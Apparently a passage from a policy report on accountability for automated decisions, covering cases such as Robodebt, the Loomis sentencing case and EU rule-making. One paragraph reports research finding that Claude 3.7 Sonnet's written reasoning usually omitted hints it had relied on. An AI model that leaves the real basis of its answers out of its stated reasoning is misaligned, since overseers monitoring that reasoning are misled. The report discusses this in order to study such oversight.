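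A state judge, Wendell Griffen, issued the decisive order in May 2018 on procedural grounds. He found that the state had not given adequate public notice before applying the formula to about 8,000 people, and he barred its use until the state had properly adopted a rule (Associated Press, 2018). The state then adopted an emergency rule and kept using the formula. Griffen held the state in contempt, but the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned that finding by five votes to two because the state had done what his order required (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette).

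Arkansas officials had admitted that they did not understand the software, but they could not return to nurses' judgement either. CMS told the state in June 2018 that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

Arkansas introduced a different system in 2019. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the claimants' side, says that the system found 30% of people in the programme ineligible and that many lost care before they could appeal, even though the state had received more than 20 warnings. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 and change its procedures to settle a lawsuit by three disabled residents, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

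### A secret score at sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court tolerated more secrecy than the Idaho judge had. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. The sentencing judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores and gave him six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the vendor kept the weights secret, and that it was unfair for the software to take his sex into account.

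The court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the answers he had given and the public records behind the score, and because the judge had other reasons for it. The court barred future judges from treating a score as decisive, and required each report containing one to warn them that the formula was secret and that studies had questioned its treatment of minority defendants. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court had refused the vendor's offer to file a brief.

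A warning to be careful does not help a judge decide how far to trust the score. An Idaho resident won access to the scoring materials in a dispute over a care budget, but Loomis did not, even though he faced prison. He served his sentence, and the ruling in his case did not require the vendor to disclose or change anything.

### Two national scandals

Australia's Robodebt scheme operated from 2015 to 2019 and used arithmetic, not machine learning. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The software counted A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person truthfully reported none, and calculated a debt. The person then had to disprove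 it, often with payslips from years earlier.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this kind of averaging did not fit the law. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. It heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

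The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in a first settlement, then agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. Taxpayers bore those costs. The public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the code of conduct, but some had already left and could no longer face most sanctions.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal combined a harsh rule with a predictive model. For years the tax authority reclaimed families' entire childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. From 2013 it also used a model trained on past cases to choose which applications staff would check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that staff were not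 told why the model had selected the cases they received.

The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte returned to office after an election two months later. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority, so one part of the state paid another. Administrative judges upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019, which shows that an appeal is of little use when the court interprets the law as the agency does.

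These cases mostly support the deflationists. Lawyers, inquiries and journalists could trace each failure to an organisation's choices, such as using bad data, ignoring legal advice or buying a product with a secret manual, without having to blame an unpredictable machine. But it took years of litigation or a national scandal to hold those organisations to account, and compensation came late and mostly from public money.

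### Technological due process

The legal scholar Danielle Citron anticipated much of this in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Traditional procedure separates rulemaking, in which the public can comment, from decisions about individuals, who can ask for a hearing. Software combines the two. Programmers change a rule without public comment as they translate it into code, and the code then applies their version to everyone. Citron's main example was Colorado's benefits system, in which programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules.

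Citron recommended that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that agencies test their software against sample cases and let outsiders examine it. Hearing officers, she argued, should learn about people's tendency to defer to computers and explain in detail why they relied on one. She also argued that courts weighing the benefits of a hearing should count the benefits to other people. Paying an expert to examine the code may seem excessive in one person's case, but an error found there may affect thousands of others.

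European law gives individuals more direct rights. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighed her data, and argued it only supplied scores while lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny making a decision, and the lender could say it didn't know how the score worked. The same reasoning could apply to vendors that score patients or insurance applicants, but national courts must decide how strongly a buyer has to rely on a score for Article 22 to apply.

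In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had actually used her data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The company could, for example, tell her how different data would have changed the outcome. If it claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

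Under this approach, a company can keep its formula from competitors without escaping scrutiny. The approach does not cover police investigations, which fall under separate EU legislation, and an accurate explanation of a credit score does not establish whether the lender should have used the score.

### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Many laws rely on a person to catch software's mistakes. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect, and that requiring human review can make a faulty system seem safe while shifting blame to front-line staff. In that case, the law itself creates the crumple zone Elish describes. Green would instead make agencies show, before they adopt a system, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports their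 oversight plan. The public could then review that justification.

Experiments support much of his concern. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

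Other findings are more favourable. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found no general tendency to follow an algorithm more than the same advice from a human expert. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a child welfare tool to show some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. The workers had other information about each family and could see that the score did not match it.

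Idaho provides similar evidence. Before the department abolished human reconsideration of budgets, staff raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. People who ask for a review tend to have stronger cases, so this does not mean that 62% of all budgets were wrong. But it was a clear warning about the tool, and the department lost this source of warnings when it ended the reviews.

An agency therefore can't learn much from how often reviewers overrule a system alone. A low rate may mean that the software is accurate or that nobody is reading the files. The agency could find out by slipping cases with known errors into the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch, much as airports test security staff with fake images of weapons. Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, could not have passed such a test. Reviewers also need independent information, enough time and the power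 to change the result.

### What closes the gap in practice

Accountability starts with notice, because people cannot challenge a decision they do not know about. But notice alone may achieve little, as in Arkansas, where the state announced its formula and went on using it. Some people also receive no letter and no decision to challenge, such as patients whom a care management model ranks too low.

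When a decision comes with reasons, the person affected can spot a wrong fact, such as a missing diagnosis. They can rarely tell from those reasons that a whole group fares worse, because each person sees only one case. An appeal can correct the result only for the person who brings it. Idaho's programme had about 3,600 participants, so an error rate of 15% would affect about 540 of them. If one in ten of those people appealed and won, about 486 would still have too little.

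Records let someone else look for the pattern. An agency should keep the inputs, the software version, the threshold, the score and any change a reviewer made. This has to be a legal duty, because vendors may not design their products to keep records. Axon, for example, designed its AI tool for drafting police reports to discard the first draft. But records only help if someone with access and expertise reads them.

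Liability gives an organisation a reason to do its own checks. It works better against companies than against governments, because companies lose their own money while governments spend the public's. American states are also generally immune from federal lawsuits seeking payment for past losses, so claimants often win only a change in future treatment. Liability can even discourage checking. Idaho's department had meant to test its budget tool regularly, but a manager testified that it stopped on legal advice while the lawsuit was under way.

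An audit can find errors without waiting for victims to complain. Adler, Jain and colleagues (2023), writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, caution that auditors need independence, expertise and money, and that the standards they apply contain value judgements. An audit can also come too late to protect people. Michigan's unemployment software produced roughly 48,000 fraud accusations, and a state review found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, but only after people had already faced the accusations.

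Even an early and accurate audit needs somebody with the power to act on it. In August 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman reported that the tax authority had wrongly stopped childcare benefits for hundreds of families and urged it to compensate them. The ombudsman could not order the authority to pay, and most of the families waited more than two years for any money.

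## How do legislatures, regulators, standards bodies and vendors compare as rule-makers?

Legislatures, regulators, standards bodies and vendors all write rules for AI in healthcare, insurance and policing. Courts rarely write these rules, but they can strike some down.

| | Legislature | Regulator | Standards body | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Voters elect its members | A statute gives it power | A government asks it for standards | Customers sign its contracts |
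| Expertise | Broad, with little technical depth | Specialist staff, often short of AI skills | Deep, and mostly from industry | Knows its own product best |
| Speed | Usually years | Months to years | Usually years | Can be days |
| Openness | Public debates and votes | Usually published drafts, comments and reasons | Mostly closed meetings | Publishes what it chooses |
| Independence from those it regulates | Open to lobbying | Varies, and can weaken over time | Low, since their employees help write the text | None, since it regulates itself |
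| Removal or reversal | Elections, repeal, courts | New appointees, the legislature, courts | The government can decline to use a standard | Customers can leave, or a law can overrule it |

These are typical cases with many exceptions. Some insurance commissioners are elected, for example, and CMS started the WISeR pilot only six months after announcing it. The commissioners' national association partly fits two columns because it is a private body made up of public officials.

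### How the law controls expert agencies

Long before AI, legislatures had to supervise agencies that knew more than they did. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) identifies two problems with this. One is that an agency understands its field better than the legislators who created it and the judges who review it. The other is that it may drift from its public purpose, for instance by growing too close to the industry it oversees. American administrative law deals with both through controls that a non-expert can apply.

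Control starts with the statute, which must give the agency an "intelligible principle". Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority. This test is easy to pass. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, also titled *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, notes that the Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the precedents allow the Court to be stricter in future. For now, the words "reasonable and necessary" very probably give CMS enough guidance.

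Agencies must normally consult the public on binding rules, so courts have also made them disclose their evidence. In 1977 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a Food and Drug Administration rule on heating smoked fish, because the agency had not disclosed the scientific data behind it or answered the objection that the heat would ruin whitefish as a product. By the same reasoning, an agency that wrote a risk model into a rule would have to disclose the tests it relied on.

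The agency must then give its reasons, which courts examine under "hard look review". In 1983 the Supreme Court set aside the government's decision to drop a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars. The Court objected that the agency had abandoned the whole requirement because drivers could detach the belts, without considering whether to require airbags alone. It did not claim to know more about car safety than the agency did. Courts also consider only the reasons the agency had at the time, so its lawyers cannot invent better ones later.

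### The end of Chevron deference

Under the 1984 *Chevron* ruling, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they preferred another. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. According to Caputo, the Court had concluded that deference gave agencies too much autonomy with too little oversight.

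At the hearing in *Loper Bright*, Justice Elena Kagan used AI as an example in favor of deferring to agencies. She argued that Congress could not foresee what a law on AI would need to cover and would want experts, not judges, to fill the gaps. This matters to any agency applying an old statute to new software, because a company can now ask a court to prefer the company's reading of the statute to the agency's. If the company wins, the agency has to wait for Congress to change the law.

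*Loper Bright* changes less for coverage decisions than it may appear to. The Supreme Court recognised in that case that a statute can leave an agency room to choose, for example with words like "reasonable" or "appropriate". Judges then enforce the limits of that choice and check that the agency explained it. CMS therefore keeps a good deal of discretion over what is "reasonable and necessary", though a court would decide whether CMS had the power to delegate the reviewing.

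### What these controls suggest for delegating to AI

Coglianese and Lehr asked whether agencies may use machine learning under existing law. Caputo asks whether administrative law could also guide people who delegate decisions to AI systems, since they too would rely on an expert they may not understand and whose aims may differ from theirs. He focuses mainly on governing AI itself. In one of his examples, a developer uses an AI system to work out how risky a new model must look before it needs a comprehensive safety evaluation.

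Caputo would let the AI system do the research and propose that threshold if people first gave it clear guidance and it followed a set process. An accountable person might still have to accept or reject the proposal. People might also decide a few matters largely themselves, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI. He also wants AI systems that make governance decisions to consider and respond to public input.

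The same arrangement could work for the insurer in the earlier example with two settings. Software could calculate the errors at each threshold and recommend one, but only after somebody with the authority to set *w*, the weight given to a wrongful flag, had done so. Without that figure, the software has no basis for choosing a threshold, and whoever configures it will supply one.

The requirement to give reasons is harder to transfer to AI. Caputo suggests that AI systems should have to explain their decisions, and that researchers might one day verify those explanations better than anyone can verify a human official's. They could examine the model's internal workings or monitor the reasoning it writes before answering. But that reasoning can be incomplete. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints into test questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hints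 the model had used only about a quarter of the time. A court would find an official's explanation inadequate if it left out the actual basis for the decision.

Administrative law also works partly because a minister can dismiss the head of an agency and a legislature can cut the agency's budget. Software has no job or budget to lose, so these threats have to be aimed at the people who chose it. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law does not fit many of the problems of AI governance.

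### When a private company decides

WISeR raises a separate legal question because private vendors review the treatment requests. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts limit the government's ability to give its power to private bodies.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the people they governed. Congress then passed a law that let boards of coal companies only propose minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite* (1940).

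*FCC v. Consumers' Research* applied both precedents to a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for poor and rural Americans, among others. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes phone companies pay a percentage of their revenue into the fund. To set the percentage, a private non-profit company projects the fund's costs and totals phone companies' expected revenue, and the FCC divides the costs by the revenue. The rate for early 2022 was 25.2%, so a company expecting $10 million in revenue owed $2.52 million.

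Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that the non-profit was really setting the charge because the FCC "rubber-stamped" its figures. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. The FCC appoints the non-profit's board and approves its budget. The non-profit may not make policy, must ask the FCC when a rule is unclear, and has no power over the final figure. Anyone it wrongs can ask the FCC to review the matter from scratch.

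It was enough for the Court that the company's recommendations could not take effect "without an agency's say-so", however often the FCC corrected them. Kagan, who wrote the opinion, pointed out that a lack of corrections could mean the FCC was not paying attention, but also that it had settled disagreements informally beforehand or had given the company a task that left little to dispute. When human reviewers rarely overrule software, the reason is similarly unclear.

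For a vendor that decides claims, the test is whether it works under a public agency that keeps the final decision. WISeR meets part of this test because CMS chooses the treatments, audits the vendors and can remove them, and the coverage criteria are public. But a vendor's refusal takes effect without any government employee approving it, and the contractor that must then deny the claim is also private. GAO noted this transfer of authority when it classified the WISeR notice as a rule. A patient can eventually appeal to a government judge if the claim is large enough, but only after having the treatment.

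The government could reasonably argue that vendors apply criteria to individual cases, whereas the coal producers wrote rules for an industry. In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Supreme Court let hearing officers chosen by private insurers make final decisions on some Medicare claims. But it relied on the fact that those insurers paid claims with federal money and gained nothing by refusing them. WISeR vendors keep a share of the savings, which puts them closer to the coal producers and makes the payment formula the pilot's weakest point in both law and policy.

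Even if CMS lost such a case, it might only need to have an official sign each refusal. Courts would probably accept the signature as control, although experiments on human review suggest that it could help the patient very little. Like the ordinary nondelegation doctrine, this doctrine does not help most people with commercial insurance.

### Who writes Europe's technical standards?

The EU gives private bodies a larger formal role. Its AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and to allow human oversight, but it does not define these requirements precisely enough to test software against them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has asked two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that are precise enough for testing.

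Companies do not have to follow the standards, but most are likely to, because a company that chose another method would have to prove that it was good enough. A high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard receives a "presumption of conformity" once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's official journal, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026. Authorities then presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

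For police software, the standards can also affect who checks the product. Under the Act as passed in 2024, a developer of facial recognition software may assess its own product if it fully applies the relevant standards; otherwise it must use an outside assessor.

The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. They send delegations to a joint AI committee, JTC 21, and vote on its drafts. Most of the experts who write the drafts are volunteers whose employers pay for their time, which favours large companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Organisations that represent consumers and workers can attend and comment but cannot vote.

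Engineers who build these systems know which properties can be reliably measured, which is a good reason to involve industry. But the standards also require value judgements, such as which differences in error between groups a developer has to test for. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021, when the Act was still a draft, that much of the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies. Standards bodies had normally charged for access to harmonised standards, but in March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the public interest required free access to a set of toy safety standards, because harmonised standards are part of EU law.

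The Commission keeps some control because it can refuse to publish a standard's reference, and it can write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver. In American case law, this is closer to *Sunshine Anthracite* than to *Carter Coal*. But an official who receives a long technical text several years late is under pressure to accept it.

Delays in writing the standards have already changed the law. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extension to August 2025. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments amended the Act, partly because the standards were not ready. The rules for high-risk uses such as life and health insurance pricing and police biometrics were due to apply in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2, 2027. For AI built into products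 that already have EU safety rules, which in the original Act included medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. The bans on certain police uses did not depend on standards and already apply.

The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026 and covers developers' internal quality management. The others are still in development. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only postponed the problem, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Supporters of those demands could also object to the delay, since patients and insurance applicants must wait 16 months longer for protections that legislators had already approved.

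### Vendors' own rules

Companies that supply general AI models publish usage policies that tell customers what they may do with the models. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including medicine, insurance and law enforcement, without human review. Anthropic has a similar requirement for some health and insurance uses. These terms can apply to customers in states or countries that have no law on the subject.

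The other kind describes how the model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Both let a business, such as a hospital, customise the model within limits that the developer sets. The public can at least read these documents, whereas normally only EviCore and its clients can learn EviCore's approval threshold.

Vendors' rules are weakest in enforcement. A patient has no contract with the company that built the model and usually cannot make that company enforce its policy against an insurer. The company sees only part of what its customers do and loses revenue if it cuts one off. It can also rewrite the policy at any time. A rule that merely required human review would not have stopped Cigna's bulk denials, because doctors signed them.

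The federal government has tried to add outside checks by agreement. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Such an agreement takes much less time than a statute, but Congress did not vote on it. It also covers the developers' safety controls, which have little bearing on where an insurer or police force sets its threshold.

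### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts for national security work barred customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth told his department that its AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept such a term, and the company refused a day before the deadline.

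Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude companies whose products could expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two laws.

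Federal courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August a judge in California set one aside as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the government had banned defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, and calls the record behind these actions "slim". On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for it, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

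Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

One argument for letting a company refuse is its freedom to decide what it sells. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, which matters a great deal if the model helps choose whom to kill. "Any lawful use" can also include uses that elected representatives never approved, since a new kind of surveillance may be lawful simply because Congress has not legislated on it. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense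 Supply Risk Ban*).

The case for the government is that voters can remove a president but not the board of an AI company. If several suppliers imposed their own limits, private executives would be making part of the country's defence policy. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces operational uncertainty when an essential vendor reserves control over lawful uses. Two of the appeals judges had a related worry about the technology. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

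The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The government has a strong case against a vendor that could interfere with a system after the military has come to depend on it, and that case supports choosing another supplier. It has a much weaker case for penalising the company in its dealings with other customers. Even Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Anthropic's case establishes that the company may refuse to take part in mass surveillance, but its refusal does not prevent the surveillance if a competitor is willing to help. Only Congress could settle the policy for every vendor and every future defence secretary.

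A police force could face the same dispute on a smaller scale. A city council that has openly approved a facial recognition policy has a better claim than the software company to set the policy's terms. The company may still refuse to sell, as Microsoft and Amazon did in 2020.

### Can Washington override state AI laws?

States make many of the American rules on AI in insurance and policing. The Trump administration wants fewer state rules. In November 2025 the president said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Under the principle of pre-emption, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law.

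So far, the administration has mostly tried to limit state AI laws without a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

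Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, was the Federal Trade Commission's main example. It required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions, including some in healthcare. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced it with a law based mainly on notice, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026. Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the commission was targeting regulations Colorado had already repealed. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore change a state's law without a federal statute or a court ruling, though Colorado's legislators also disagreed among themselves about the original act.

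The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). States could still make rules for organisations that use AI and for their own AI purchases, so California's law on insurers' medical reviews and most state rules on police use would probably survive.

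In November Trahan proposed going further by making federal law a minimum that states could exceed. The bill's prospects will depend partly on the new Democratic House, which takes over in January. Somebody would still have to decide whether a state law that differs from the federal one is "more protective", a question raised in Broadband Breakfast. For example, a law that demands equal approval rates might protect one group of insurance applicants but raise prices for another.

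State insurance rules have extra protection from federal law. Under the 1945 law that left insurance to the states, a federal statute can override a state's insurance law only if the statute specifically concerns insurance. Congress could still pass such a statute.

National companies can fairly complain about inconsistent state rules, since a life insurer could pass Colorado's draft test for racial differences and fail another measure in New York. But a single standard helps patients and policyholders only if it sets actual requirements. If Congress removed the state rules without replacing them, insurers and vendors would set more of the criteria themselves.

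### Which choices suit which rule-maker?

Legislatures are best placed to decide what a system is for, which uses to ban and who should bear the consequences of mistakes, because these choices depend on values and do not change with each software update. The EU's legislators made such a choice when they banned certain police uses of AI outright. Legislatures are badly placed to choose a match threshold, which may need to change when the police buy a new algorithm.

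Regulators are well suited to making choices that combine values with technical evidence, such as target variables, acceptable error rates and the tests a system must pass. They can revise their decisions as evidence arrives, and must usually explain them. A regulator could ask a citizen panel about the values and its own engineers about the evidence. Standards bodies are useful for agreeing on measurements, such as how to calculate a false match rate, so that buyers can compare products. They have a weaker claim to decide how many false matches are acceptable. Vendors should make the many small design decisions that nobody else could supervise, and can set limits stricter than the law requires.

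In practice, the body that acts first often makes the choice. If a legislature requires "appropriate accuracy" and the regulator waits for a standard, the vendor's default setting becomes the rule in the meantime.

Theorists disagree about how much power a legislature may delegate. The legal scholar David Schoenbrod argued in *Power Without Responsibility* (1993) that Congress delegates hard choices to escape blame for them. Legislators can promise safe and affordable care, for example, then criticise the agency that has to refuse a treatment. Jerry Mashaw had defended delegation in *Prodelegation* (1985), arguing that because agencies answer to an elected president, they can respond when voters' wishes change without waiting for Congress to rewrite every statute. Caputo is closer to Mashaw, since he thinks Congress could not do the agencies' work and still function as a representative legislature.

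Mashaw's argument is persuasive for CMS, whose leaders change with the president, but it does not extend to a standards committee or a vendor, which no election can replace. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would still give private bodies a larger role. They have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them, and each AI company must hire one. Competition could produce better methods of oversight than an agency would develop alone. It could also reward the most lenient regulator, because the companies choose whom to hire, so the government must still be able to recognise poor results and withdraw a licence.

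## Can the people affected help write the rules?

Patients, policyholders and people stopped by the police rarely help write the rules that software applies to them. One well-documented exception is the formula that ranks Americans waiting for a kidney from a deceased donor. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code*, published by the Russell Sage Foundation, describes how patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates worked on the formula between 2004 and 2014.

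The formula belongs to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which the federal government chartered to share out donated organs. Congress told the network to distribute organs "equitably" according to medical criteria, and the network's kidney committee had to decide what that meant.

### What the kidney formula weighs

Before 2014, time on the waiting list counted most in deciding who got a kidney. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) explains that this seemed fair but ignored that some patients cannot survive a long wait. Kidneys that could have lasted for decades often went to people with few years to live. Younger patients received kidneys that wore out, and then had to rejoin the list.

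The system that began in December 2014 uses two scores. One ranks kidneys by ten facts about the donor, such as age, diabetes and cause of death. The other ranks adult patients by how long they will probably live after a transplant, using only their age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. The 20% of patients with the longest expected survival get priority for the best 20% of kidneys, although children, former living donors and people who are very hard to match mostly come before them. Expected survival does not affect who gets the other 80% of kidneys.

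Points determine the order within each group. Patients earn one point for each year of waiting, which now includes any time on dialysis before they joined the list. Those whose immune systems would reject nearly every available kidney can get about 202 points. According to *New National Allocation Policy for Deceased Donor Kidneys*, the scale reflects how rarely such patients receive an offer.

### Two proposals that failed

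The committee first considered ranking everyone by "life years from transplant", the extra years of life that a particular kidney would give each patient. If a kidney would add 20 years to a 30-year-old's life and five to a 65-year-old's, the younger patient would come first. The committee discussed the idea at a public forum in Dallas in 2007, asked for written views in OPTN's *Proposed Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008) and held a second forum in St Louis in 2009. Critics objected that older patients would lose out. Hospitals added that the ranking would change so much from one kidney to the next that they could not keep the right patients ready for surgery.

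In 2011 the committee proposed a simpler system that would match the best 20% of kidneys to the patients with the longest expected survival and give priority for the rest to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. OPTN's *Kidney Transplantation Committee Update* (2011) records 264 comments, in which transplant professionals were more favourable than patients and the public.

*Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act* (Eidelson, 2013) recounts that federal officials warned that age matching could violate the Act, which covers programmes with federal funding. The committee's chair, John Friedewald, told KFF Health News that the committee dropped age matching for this reason. But age stayed in the survival score. The Act lets a programme use age to estimate something it needs to know and cannot practically measure. A health department representative advised that age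 could stand in for conditions such as heart disease, which the network's data did not cover.

### What simulations and comments changed

The committee ran more than 50 computer simulations of how different rules would distribute kidneys. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (2013), a set of slides for the network's board, compares five options.

| Option | Extra years of life gained annually | Share of transplants for people aged 50 and over |
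|---|---|---|
| Life-years ranking with national sharing of kidneys | 34,026 | 10% |
| Life-years ranking | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and survival matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Survival matching for the best 20% of kidneys (chosen) | 8,380 | 52% |

The committee gave up three-quarters of the largest possible gain to protect older patients, who made up 63% of the waiting list. OPTN's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013) calls this "a fair compromise". With the simulations, a patient with no training in statistics could see what would be lost under each option and who would lose it, but the simulations could not show that the compromise was fair.

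The formal comment period in late 2012 changed much less. Of 225 responses through the public website, 121 supported the proposal and 96 opposed it. Forty-three of the objections concerned older patients, and 29 concerned polycystic kidney disease, an inherited illness that usually takes decades to destroy the kidneys. People with this disease tend to have fewer other illnesses than most kidney patients their age, so they argued that the score underestimated how long they would live.

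The committee left the survival score unchanged. It replied that its proposal had no fixed age limit and that a 50-year-old without diabetes, dialysis or an earlier transplant would still qualify for the best kidneys. But by its own figures, about 97% of patients aged 18 to 25 were in the favoured group, compared with 10% of those aged 46 to 55 and none of those over 55. The simulations also predicted that transplants for patients aged 50 to 64 with polycystic disease would fall from 475 a year to 412.

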